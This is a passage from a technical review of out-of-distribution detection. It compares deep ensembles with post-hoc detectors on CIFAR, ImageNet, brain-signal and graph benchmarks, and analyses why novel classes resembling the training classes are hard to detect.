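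Yang and colleagues also ran four open-set tests, in which a network trains on some classes of a dataset and has to detect the others. These are close to pure near-OOD tests because the known and new images come from the same collection. The ensemble averaged 86.1%, ahead of KNN (85.5%), energy (85.3%) and MSP (83.9%). It beat the post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10 (six classes known, four new) and Tiny ImageNet (20 known, 180 new). KNN did slightly better than the ensemble on CIFAR-100 (half the classes known, half new), and five detectors beat it on held-out digits.

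Each method ran only once, so small differences are unreliable. Some large ones look wrong too. Energy scored 71.3% on the near sets for CIFAR-100, almost ten points below the maximum logit, although the two scores usually give similar results. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three training runs, energy scored 80.9% and the maximum logit 81.1%. In the same repeat, the Mahalanobis distance rose from 66.5% to 84.2% on the near sets for CIFAR-10. The near-OOD scores of MSP, KNN and ViM changed by about a point or less, so the comparison of the ensemble with those three is more reliable.

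### Repeated runs on CIFAR

The main table of OpenOOD v1.5 has no row for deep ensembles, but Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023) provide comparable results in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*. They propose a way to make members differ more and test ordinary five-member ensembles as a baseline. They repeated the CIFAR experiments with five random seeds. Their OOD score was the highest class probability after averaging across members.

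The ensembles' members were about as accurate as the single networks in v1.5, with 95.1% for both on CIFAR-10 and 76.9% against 77.3% on CIFAR-100. The test sets are probably also the same, because the paper cites v1.5 and its CIFAR figures for one method exactly match those Zhang and colleagues published.

The supplement to *RankOOD*, a 2026 conference paper, repeats most of the v1.5 results and adds newer detectors. One of these is GEN, which uses a generalised form of entropy. The table combines the three sources, with standard deviations between runs:

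| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 91.07 ± 0.17 | 93.55 ± 0.20 | 82.55 ± 0.51 | 80.61 ± 0.51 |
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 77.76 ± 0.44 |
| Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 79.77 ± 0.61 |
| GEN | 88.20 ± 0.30 | 91.35 ± 0.69 | 81.31 ± 0.08 | 79.68 ± 0.75 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 ± 0.28 | 92.20 ± 0.21 | 80.15 ± 0.11 | 82.92 ± 0.42 |
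| KNN | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 92.96 ± 0.14 | 80.18 ± 0.15 | 82.40 ± 0.17 |
| ViM | 88.68 ± 0.28 | 93.48 ± 0.24 | 74.98 ± 0.13 | 81.70 ± 0.62 |

The order is the same as in 2022. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble scores highest on both near and far sets, but it leads KNN by only 0.4 points on near sets and ViM by 0.1 on far sets. Such small leads mean little when the experiments come from different research groups. On CIFAR-100 the differences are larger than the variation between runs. The ensemble is 1.2 points ahead of the best post-hoc detector on near sets and 2.3 points behind the best one on far sets.

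On CIFAR-100, the ensemble ranks first on near sets but falls behind KNN, the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM on far sets, because their results relative to MSP differ more between the two groups. The ensemble gains 2.3 points over MSP on near sets and 2.9 on far sets. KNN loses 0.1 points on near sets and gains 4.6 on far sets, and the relative Mahalanobis distance shows nearly the same pattern. ViM loses 5.3 points on near sets and gains 3.9 on far sets. These three detectors measure how unusual an image's features are, which on CIFAR-100 helps only with far inputs.

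Methods that change how a single network trains compete better with ensembles on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm, which keeps the length of the logit vector constant during training, scored 92.3% on near sets and 96.7% on far sets, well above the ensemble on the far sets. On CIFAR-100, it scored 78.5% on near sets and 81.5% on far sets. G-ODIN, a version of ODIN that learns its scaling during training, scored 85.7% on the far sets for CIFAR-100 but only 77.2% on the near sets.

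On the near sets for CIFAR-100, no method in the *RankOOD* supplement that trains without extra OOD images reached the ensemble's 82.6%. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a separate collection of OOD images, scored 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this high score to the similarity between that collection and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets.

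### ImageNet members that were almost copies

On ImageNet-1K the ensemble of Dereka and colleagues did much worse:

| AUROC (%), ResNet-50 | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 75.02 | 82.72 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 |

Of the 19 post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested on this network, eight scored higher than the ensemble on near sets and 15 on far sets. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against ensembles on ImageNet, especially for far inputs. But the ensemble also scored below the MSP of a single network, which it beat on CIFAR.

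The error rates suggest why. On average, one ImageNet member misclassified 25.41% of ordinary test images, and all five together misclassified 24.84%, or about 2% fewer. On CIFAR-100, combining the members reduced the error from 23.12% to 19.05%, or by about 18%. Combining the five separately initialised ImageNet networks of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues removed about 14% of the errors. Dereka and colleagues also measured the correlation between members, which was 94% on ImageNet, 63% on CIFAR-100 and 59% on CIFAR-10.

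The ImageNet members nearly always agree, probably because they began as the same network. Dereka and colleagues trained them for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) at an initial learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for their CIFAR networks. They write that they follow OpenOOD's training procedure, and in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues used the same 30 epochs and 0.001 rate to fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet. Dereka and colleagues don't state that all five members started from one such network, but a shared starting point would explain both the settings and the high correlation.

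If so, these members did not start from separate random weights and were not a deep ensemble in the usual sense. They were also less accurate than the single ResNet-50 they are compared with. The ensemble classified 75.2% of test images correctly, and the ResNet-50 in v1.5 classified 76.2%. The paper gives no detection scores for individual members, so it doesn't show whether averaging them helped detection.

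The 82.7% therefore isn't enough to determine how a real deep ensemble ranks on ImageNet-1K. Tests with separately trained members give better evidence. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, averaging the entropies of five such networks beat using one network's entropy on both near and far sets. The single-network scores in the table still show how much an ensemble would have to gain to match ASH, which is 10.5 points above MSP on the far sets but only 2.2 points above it on the near ones. A gain of about three points on each group, like the one on CIFAR, would put an ensemble that uses the top averaged probability slightly ahead of ASH on the near sets but well behind it on the far sets.

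Contaminated test data may partly explain the low near-OOD scores of the feature-based detectors on ImageNet. The *RankOOD* supplement gives results for each dataset, in a column labeled TinyImageNet, though the test sets and baseline figures are those of ImageNet-200 in v1.5. KNN trails MSP by 3.4 points on SSB-hard (77.0% against 80.4%) but by only 0.2 on NINCO (86.1% against 86.3%). Nearly all of KNN's deficit therefore comes from SSB-hard, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known classes. If an ensemble outranks KNN on the near average, part of its lead may come from that contamination.

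### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

Dereka and colleagues also tried a different score, which averages the members' logits and takes the largest result:

$$U(x) = \max_k \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_{mk}$$

Here z_mk is member m's logit for class k, and a low score marks the input as OOD. Like the energy of averaged logits, this score depends on both the members' disagreement and the overall size of their logits.

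On ImageNet-1K this raised the ensemble's far-OOD score from 82.72% to 85.80% and its near-OOD score from 75.02% to 75.21%. On CIFAR-100 the far-OOD score rose from 80.61% to 82.03%.

The change has two parts, since it replaces a probability with a logit and also moves the averaging. A single network allows a check on the first part, because one can switch from MSP to the maximum logit without averaging anything. The table shows how many points of AUROC each switch added:

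| Change in AUROC (points) | One network | Five-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 near | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 far | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 near | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 far | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| ImageNet-1K near | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-1K far | +4.3 | +3.1 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, switching to logits helps a single network at least as much as it helps the ensemble, so the improvement there comes from using logits and provides little evidence about ensembles. On the near sets for CIFAR-10, the switch helps the ensemble but harms a single network. Averaging may cancel some of the random variation in the logits' overall size, but the experiment doesn't test this.

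On CIFAR-100, the new score raises the ensemble to 82.0% on far sets, ahead of ViM and within 0.4 points of KNN and 0.9 of the relative Mahalanobis distance. Its lead on near sets grows to two points. Most of the ensemble's far-OOD deficit in the earlier tables therefore came from using probabilities as the score.

### Recent experiments with other scores

The choice of score has an even larger effect in an experiment from *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They trained small convolutional networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, then used the other five classes as the near set and images of house numbers as the far set. They compared one network with an ensemble of ten and repeated the comparison with ten seeds.

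| AUROC (%) | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| One network, MSP | 62.3 | 72.3 |
| Ten networks, mutual information | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Ten networks, KL divergence between pairs | 66.3 | 64.5 |
| Ten networks, margin-based score | 66.4 | 72.3 |

The ensemble beat the single network by about four points on new CIFAR-10 classes, whichever score it used. On house numbers it trailed by up to eight points, and only the margin-based score, which uses the gap between the leading classes as well as the members' variation, matched the single network. The experiment did not include the ensemble's own MSP or entropy, so the comparison changes both the score and the number of networks. When digits replaced photographs, mutual information from ten networks beat one network's MSP by 2.9 points on near inputs and 0.6 on far inputs.

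In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) compared a five-member ensemble with several post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10. The near set contained 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10. The ensemble's score was the variance of its members' probabilities, summed over the classes.

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100 classes | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, variance | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
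| MSP | 82.7 | 85.9 | 91.4 |
| Energy | 85.5 | 83.8 | 94.8 |
| ODIN | 85.6 | 84.7 | 95.8 |
| KNN | 84.9 | 85.0 | 99.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.5 | 60.7 | 85.6 |

The ensemble ranked first among these detectors on the new object classes and on house numbers. On random noise, the farthest of the three sets, its AUROC was higher than on the other two, but it ranked below every detector in the table except the Mahalanobis distance.

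The two leads are hard to interpret because the networks differed so much in accuracy. The ensemble classified 95.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the network behind the post-hoc detectors only 87.1%. Averaging added about one point of accuracy for Dereka and colleagues, so it can't explain most of that gap, and Ray's members must have been much better than the single network. In v1.5, KNN averaged 90.6% on the near sets for CIFAR-10 with a network that was 95% accurate, so a better network would probably have raised KNN's score here too. Unequal accuracy is less of a problem for interpreting the noise result, because the ensemble lost despite having more accurate members. The use of variance may have contributed to that loss, as Xia and Bouganis's results on disagreement suggest.

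### Brain signals

Ensembles rank differently on data other than photographs. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) studied brain–computer interfaces, which translate electrical signals from the scalp into commands. The user makes or imagines a movement, such as closing the left hand, and a network identifies which movement it was. For each person, the researchers trained networks on three of four classes and tested whether the detectors could recognise the fourth as unknown. The unknown signals come from the same person and equipment, so this is a near-OOD test in the sense that only the class changes.

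| Median AUROC (%) | BNCI2014 | Schirrmeister2017 | Stieger2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 54.2 | 58.0 | 68.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (50 passes) | 59.7 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| Softmax confidence | 54.7 | 54.5 | 66.5 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 54.3 | 67.3 |
| KNN | 54.7 | 52.8 | 62.5 |

All the methods scored low, and on BNCI2014 most did little better than guessing. Mulder and colleagues attribute this to the variability of brain signals, which often makes a network less certain about a familiar movement than about a new one. The single-network detectors did no better on average than the ensemble.

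Monte Carlo dropout, which reruns one network with random units switched off, significantly outperformed every other method across the three datasets. The ensemble was significantly better than KNN, by an estimated four points, but not significantly better than softmax confidence or energy. On Schirrmeister2017, the ensemble led softmax confidence by 3.5 points, but its results varied much more than that across people and held-out movements, with the middle half spanning 23 points.

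Detection also improved with the quality of the classifier. For the ensemble, the rank correlation between performance at classifying known movements and at detecting new ones ranged from 0.38 to 0.75 across datasets. Mulder and colleagues had no far-OOD set, so their results can't show whether the ensemble's rank would change with distance.

### Graphs

In a graph, items (nodes) are linked, and a network classifies each node partly from its neighbours. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, Tolloso and Bacciu (2025) left some classes out of training in six graphs and tested whether detectors could find the nodes from those classes. They tested the ensemble with two scores, its aleatoric and its epistemic uncertainty. The last column gives the best of five single-network detectors: energy, KNN, ODIN, Mahalanobis and GNNSafe, a version of energy for graphs.

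| AUROC (%) | Ensemble, aleatoric | Ensemble, epistemic | Best single-network detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 74.0 | 30.2 | 58.3 (energy) |
| Squirrel | 58.3 | 59.1 | 53.8 (Mahalanobis) |
| ArXiv | 58.2 | 65.5 | 59.5 (Mahalanobis) |
| Patents | 48.2 | 60.4 | 58.7 (Mahalanobis) |
| Coauthor | 95.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 (GNNSafe) |
| Reddit2 | 58.8 | 72.1 | 69.0 (Mahalanobis) |

Tolloso and Bacciu conclude that the ensemble beat all these baselines, but this holds only if one picks the better of its two scores for each graph, which requires knowing the results. With the aleatoric score on every graph, the ensemble leads on three of the six. With the epistemic score, it leads on four and trails by 0.01 points on a fifth, Coauthor. On Chameleon, however, the epistemic score does far worse than chance, meaning the ensemble was usually more uncertain about familiar nodes than about new ones.

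How well the ensemble compares depends on how its rivals are chosen. The last column lists the best detector for each graph, selected after the results were known. If the Mahalanobis distance were chosen in advance for all six graphs, it would do worse than the ensemble's epistemic score on every graph except Chameleon.

The datasets also differ in what counts as a new class. In Coauthor the classes are fields of research, and every detector except KNN and Mahalanobis reached at least 94%. In ArXiv and Patents they are periods of publication, and in Chameleon and Squirrel they are levels of web traffic. An unseen period or traffic level may look much like neighboring ones, which probably contributes to the low scores. As with the brain signals, there was no separate far-OOD set.

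### Five networks against one

An ensemble of five networks takes more computing time than a post-hoc detector, but published running times can overstate the difference. In the CIFAR-100 tests of Yang and colleagues, the ensemble took 15,380 seconds and KNN took 85, a ratio of about 180. The ensemble's time includes training, while KNN's doesn't because it uses an already trained network. A fifth of the ensemble's time is about 3,080 seconds, close to the 3,086 seconds taken by a data-augmentation method that trained one network. The ensemble would therefore take about five times as long for someone who has to train the classifier anyway, but the difference would be closer to the published one for someone who already has a trained classifier.

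At test time, MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct each need one pass per image and almost no further computation, while the ensemble needs five passes. Zhang and colleagues found that some other detectors, including KNN and ASH, could increase the time per image by orders of magnitude. They did not time an ensemble, but five passes may not be slower than one pass followed by a search through stored features.

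PixMix, which blends training pictures with patterned images such as fractals, took 4,537 seconds to train in the 2022 benchmark, less than a third of the ensemble's time. With one network, it scored 93.1% near and 95.7% far on CIFAR-10, better than the ensemble on both. On CIFAR-100 it scored 79.6% near, which was worse than the ensemble, and 85.5% far, which was better.

RankOOD is closer to the ensemble in training compute. It teaches a network to rank all the classes in a fixed order for each predicted class, and treats departures from that order as a sign that an input is OOD. Training takes 300 to 500 epochs, compared with a total of 500 for five networks trained for 100 epochs each. Each RankOOD epoch also took about two thirds longer than a LogitNorm epoch on CIFAR-10. The ensemble did better on the near sets for both CIFAR-10 (91.1% against 90.2%) and CIFAR-100 (82.6% against 80.7%).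 On the far sets, the two were nearly level on CIFAR-10, and RankOOD led by three points on CIFAR-100. RankOOD also runs only one network at test time, instead of the ensemble's five.

Gillis, Xu and colleagues tested a substitute that needs much less compute, in which 32 separate last layers share the rest of one ResNet-18. With mutual information as the detection score, the best version reached 85.8% near and 91.2% far on CIFAR-10, close to the same network's MSP (85.9% and 90.9%) and below KNN (88.7% and 93.4%). Sharing nearly all the layers therefore gave almost none of the improvement over MSP that comes from training the networks separately.

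The ensemble's advantage may also come from its greater accuracy, since a network that recognises more of the familiar images should raise fewer false alarms. On CIFAR-100, Dereka and colleagues' five-member ensemble classified 81.0% of images correctly, about four points more than a single member did. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage in OOD detection for two transformers that were about five points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The benchmarks don't include a single network that matches the ensemble's accuracy and was trained in the same way, so they can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of ensembling.

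Training recipes can matter as much as the number of networks. Dereka and colleagues trained both single networks and ensembles of five with Outlier Exposure:

| AUROC (%), Outlier Exposure | One network, near | Five, near | One network, far | Five, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3 | 89.6 | 81.4 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |

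Both columns use the same training method, so this is a fairer test of ensembling than comparing an ensemble with an unrelated detector. The ensemble scored higher in every group, by 1.3 to 2.5 points on near sets and 1.5 to 3.1 on far sets. Yet on ImageNet-200, better training helped as much as adding four networks. A single Outlier Exposure network from Zhang and colleagues matched the ensemble of five, scoring 84.8% near and 89.0% far. Its accuracy was 85.8%, against 77.6% for the single networks of Dereka and colleagues.

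These results also show that ensembling and other detection methods can work together. A benchmark table compares an ensemble using a basic score with a single network using a sophisticated one, but one could also compute the sophisticated score for each ensemble member and average the results. The OpenOOD tables contain no such entry for KNN or the relative Mahalanobis distance. The far-OOD deficit on CIFAR-100 has therefore been shown only for ensemble scores based on predicted probabilities, and may not apply to ensembles that use their members' features.

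## Why new classes close to the training classes are hard to detect

On the near sets for CIFAR-100, the five-member ensemble of Dereka and colleagues scored higher than every post-hoc detector, but its AUROC was only about 83%. This means that in roughly one in six pairs of a known-class image and a new-class image, the ensemble rated the known-class image as more unfamiliar. The usual explanation is that a new class shares features that the networks learned to associate with a similar known class. Members trained on the same data learn similar features, so they choose the same wrong class or split their probability between the same classes. Difficult images of known classes get similar scores, so no threshold can separate them from images of the new class.

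There is good evidence that new classes close to the training classes share features with them, and that difficult images from the training classes make detection harder. The evidence that ensemble members make the same mistakes is weaker, which helps explain how an ensemble can miss many close inputs and still rank first.

### Features tied to a known class

Training rewards a classifier only for learning features that separate its training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). The network's features for pictures of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network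 did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs.

The overlap doesn't always match what people consider similar. When a small network was trained only on automobiles and trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Training on so few classes exaggerates the problem, since a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes has to learn to tell cats from dogs.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) used larger sets of classes to test the effect of shared features. One of their datasets contains 200 bird species with labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They trained a network on 100 species and sorted the other 100 by how closely their attributes matched those of a training species. They did the same for aircraft models, and for ImageNet they used distances in the WordNet hierarchy. They used the maximum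 logit as the OOD score.

| AUROC (%), Vaze and colleagues | Less similar new classes | More similar new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet | 78.7 | 72.8 |

These groups are based on attributes and word meanings rather than detector performance, so the grouping itself does not guarantee lower scores for similar classes. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret than the other two because SSB-hard is drawn from its harder group, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found many objects from known classes in SSB-hard.

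*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of networks to confidently mistake new classes for very similar known ones.

A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because it doesn't use the right ones. To separate these causes, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a linear classifier on features from images labelled as ImageNet or OOD. Real detectors don't have these labels. Even this classifier made errors on new classes from ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked dataset. With features from the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than five points below 100%.

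Using the OOD images to choose the best feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. The features therefore contained much of the useful information, but finding it would require knowing the new classes. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and plants.

The paper calls the errors of the linear classifier irreducible. They are irreducible only for linear detectors that use the final features of one network. An ensemble has five sets of features, and a linear classifier using all of them might make fewer errors.

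The last layer can also discard useful information. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose in *COSTARR* that small weights in this layer suppress features that would help separate new classes from known ones. Their detector uses the features both before and after the weights act on them, and they found that both versions contributed to its performance. Every member of an ensemble computes its probabilities after this suppression, so averaging them can't restore what the weights removed.

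### Missing features and new features

The familiarity hypothesis is that logit-based detectors succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

Suppose the "dog" logit is the sum of four features (fur, muzzle, ears and tail), and a typical dog activates each at strength 3, for a logit of 12. A teapot that activates only one feature, at strength 1, gets a logit of 1 and looks unfamiliar. A wolf may activate all four at strength 3 and also get 12. The wolf's longer legs and narrower chest don't affect the logit if the network has no features for them.

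If the hypothesis is right, a detector can wrongly flag a photograph of a dog half hidden behind a sofa as unfamiliar, because some of the dog's familiar features are out of sight. It can also miss an unknown machine photographed next to a dog, because the dog's familiar features are all visible.

*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports two experiments in support of the hypothesis. For networks trained on handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than noise or noisy digits. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, resized OOD images were harder to detect than cropped ones, which the paper attributes to resized images having more familiar features. Both results also fit any other explanation in which images similar to the training data are harder to detect.

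*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) points out that an anomaly detector relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies whose novelty lies in something the network doesn't represent.

Müller and Hein found that images of new classes in NINCO often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet's test images, so these new classes didn't activate the features less overall. The hypothesis could still hold if the images activate some features of several classes but not the full set for any one class.

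If the hypothesis is right, five ensemble members should measure an image's familiarity more reliably than one, but they still wouldn't measure its novelty. Averaging should help when some members have learned a dog feature that wolves lack, but it can't help when wolves have every feature that the members use to recognise dogs.

### How similar the members' mistakes are

Starting from different random weights would not have made the features that distinguish a dog any more useful for classifying airplanes, cats and trucks, so it is plausible that ensemble members often lack the same information.

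Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, provide some evidence on why near-OOD classes are hard to detect. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes, such as flowers or large carnivores. They used two classes from each group for training and the other three as near-OOD classes, then averaged the predicted probabilities over all images of each new class. A single ResNet-18 gave relatively high average probabilities to known classes from the same group, and an ensemble of five gave similar averages.

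This comparison can't show whether the members agree about individual images. For N images and M members, the order of averaging makes no difference:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(k \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_m(k \mid x_i)$$

The ensemble's average for a new class is always the mean of its members' averages. Two members can have identical averages and still disagree about every image. For example, one member might label half of the wolves "dog" and the other half "cat", while a second member does the opposite. The result therefore shows that members share general tendencies, such as associating new flowers with known flowers, but they may still make different mistakes on particular images.

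Other results suggest that members do disagree more about close new classes than about typical familiar images. If they agreed equally about both, mutual information (MI) would have an AUROC of about 50%, but it was well above that in the near-OOD tests by Hofman and colleagues and by Xia and Bouganis.

An ensemble can still detect a new class when its members all split their probability between the same training classes, because the entropy of their averaged prediction is high. Entropy fails to distinguish the new class only when many images from the training classes also have high entropy.

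### A wolf and an unusual dog

This invented example shows how images of a known class can make an image of a new class hard to detect. Five ensemble members trained on CIFAR-10 receive three pictures: a wolf (a CIFAR-100 class), a dog of an unusual breed, and an ordinary dog. For simplicity, each member splits its probability between "dog" and "cat" only.

| | Wolf (OOD) | Unusual dog (ID) | Ordinary dog (ID) |
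|---|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities for "dog" | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.99 from all five |
| Averaged probability for "dog" | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Average entropy | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| MI | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The unusual dog looks less familiar than the wolf on every score, so any threshold that flags the wolf also flags the dog. MI is no better than the other scores because the ensemble members disagree more about the dog than about the wolf.

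Overlap with difficult familiar images prevents perfect detection, but AUROC can still be high if those images are rare. In the same example, if 19 of every 20 familiar images resembled the ordinary dog and one resembled the unusual dog, the wolf would get a higher OOD score than 95% of familiar images.

Kim and colleagues found this kind of overlap in a second benchmark, which used 200 ImageNet classes for training and 200 related classes as the near-OOD set. Both a single ResNet-152 and an ensemble of five assigned slightly higher top probabilities to near-OOD images than to misclassified images from the training classes. A threshold that catches most of the near-OOD images would therefore also flag most of those misclassified images.

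The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) measures this difficulty. Images are accepted in order of confidence, and the AURC is the share of errors among the accepted images, averaged over all cut-offs. Lower values are better. For a single network, the AURC was 0.042 when the errors were misclassified images from the training classes and 0.283 when they were near-OOD images.

This difference exaggerates the difficulty of close classes, because AURC also depends on how many errors the test contains. The near-OOD test had 10,000 errors and the other had only about 1,900, with about 8,100 correct predictions in both. If errors make up a share r of the images, random ordering gives an AURC of about r, while perfect ordering gives

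$$r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

On this scale, the result for near-OOD images is about 25% of the way from perfect to random ordering, and the result for misclassified images is about 14%. Near-OOD images are still harder than misclassified images to separate from correct predictions, but by a factor of about two rather than seven.

Flagging a misclassified image from a known class can be a false alarm, depending on the detector's purpose. Kim and colleagues argue that a system should flag every prediction that is likely to be wrong, including mistakes on known classes. They therefore also computed the AURC counting misclassified, near-OOD and far-OOD images all as errors. The ensemble had the best result of the ten methods on both benchmarks. For a user who wants to detect only new classes, however, flags on misclassified images from known classes are still false alarms.

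*A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) studies classifiers trained on unreliable labels. These classifiers make more mistakes, and the paper finds that most detectors confuse misclassified familiar images with OOD inputs.

### Uncertainty about the label

The central claim of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* is that uncertainty about an image's label is not evidence that its class is new. A softmax classifier estimates the probability of each class on the assumption that one of the known classes is correct. Detection needs the probability of that assumption:

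$$P(k \mid x) = P(\text{known} \mid x) \times P(k \mid x, \text{known})$$

The classifier provides only the last factor, the probability of each class given that the picture shows a known class. It can therefore give "dog" a probability of 0.99 when the picture shows a wolf, or give "cat" and "dog" 0.5 each when the picture does show one of them.

To test this, the paper used ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several known classes. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor has more than one correct label, so uncertainty about it is reasonable and would not necessarily be lower in a more accurate classifier. Detectors based on logits separated these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

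The paper also shows that networks are often confident about new classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, a detector using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a ResNet-50 also accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images. It accepted 66.2% of Textures images and 70.3% of iNaturalist images, so the problem is worse for hard new classes but not limited to them.

The "striped" category of Textures is a less convincing example. The detectors did no better than chance on it, but a striped picture may show a zebra, which is a known class, so some of the confident predictions may have been correct.

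Adding an "unknown" class to the classifier didn't solve the problem of detecting new classes close to the training classes. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It labelled bottles and cans as unknown but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

The paper extends its criticism to deep ensembles and other methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. This uncertainty about the correct weights shrinks as the training set grows. It would disappear with unlimited images of the known classes, but new classes would still exist. An image can therefore have low epistemic uncertainty without belonging to a known class.

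Its experiment used features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. A Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the best weights, represented the uncertainty about that layer's weights. With more training data, the distribution became narrower and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single set of weights.

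This result may not apply to deep ensembles. When the features are fixed, fitting the last layer has essentially one best solution, and more data brings the plausible solutions closer together. But whole networks trained from different starting weights can agree on all familiar images while using different features, so they may keep disagreeing about new ones. More data also makes a classifier more accurate, which could improve detection even if disagreement shrinks.

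The general criticism is correct in that no softmax score measures novelty directly. But a score can still be useful if it tends to be higher for new classes. This tendency is strong on CIFAR-10's near sets, where ensemble confidence had an AUROC of 91%. The authors selected the multi-label photographs because the tendency does not hold there.

### Better classifiers separate close classes better

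Label uncertainty is a better signal of a new class when the classifier makes fewer mistakes on the known ones. Vaze and colleagues used three methods to train one small network design on some of a dataset's classes, then tested it on the rest. Across the usual small benchmarks, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the new ones.

They also compared networks of many designs trained on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both groups. If accuracy matters more for close classes, as the comparison across designs suggests, an ensemble's extra accuracy should help most with those classes.

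In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) report a weaker relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.667. They trained nine network designs on 54 classes of plankton and similar organisms, and used 26 related classes as the near set. The evidence is limited because there were few designs and their accuracies were close. The four ResNets, for example, ranged only from 94.9% to 95.4%, so small differences between training runs could change their order. None of the 22 detectors they tested was a deep ensemble.

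A simple identity shows how accuracy can affect detection. Let a be the share of familiar images that the network classifies correctly. Let A_c be the AUROC of new images against those images, and A_w the AUROC of new images against the misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_c + (1-a)\,A_w$$

Kim and colleagues found that near-OOD images get slightly higher confidence than misclassified ones, so A_w is probably a little below 50%. Each familiar image that moves from the misclassified group to the correct group should therefore raise the overall AUROC.

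Their results allow a rough estimate of this effect:

| Kim and colleagues | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, five | Near AUROC, one network | Near AUROC, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classes | 74.4% | 79.5% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet classes | 81.1% | 84.3% | 77.5% | 79.1% |

If A_w is 45%, which is a guess, the single networks' results give an A_c of about 81% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on ImageNet. If A_w and A_c stayed the same in the ensemble, its higher accuracy would add about 1.8 points of AUROC on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on ImageNet. The measured gains were 3.4 and 1.6 points.

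This estimate probably overstates the contribution of accuracy, because it assumes that newly corrected images get the same scores as other correct ones. An image that only some members classify correctly tends to have a low averaged confidence. The remaining gain could come from averaging out the members' separate detection errors, as Xia and Bouganis propose.

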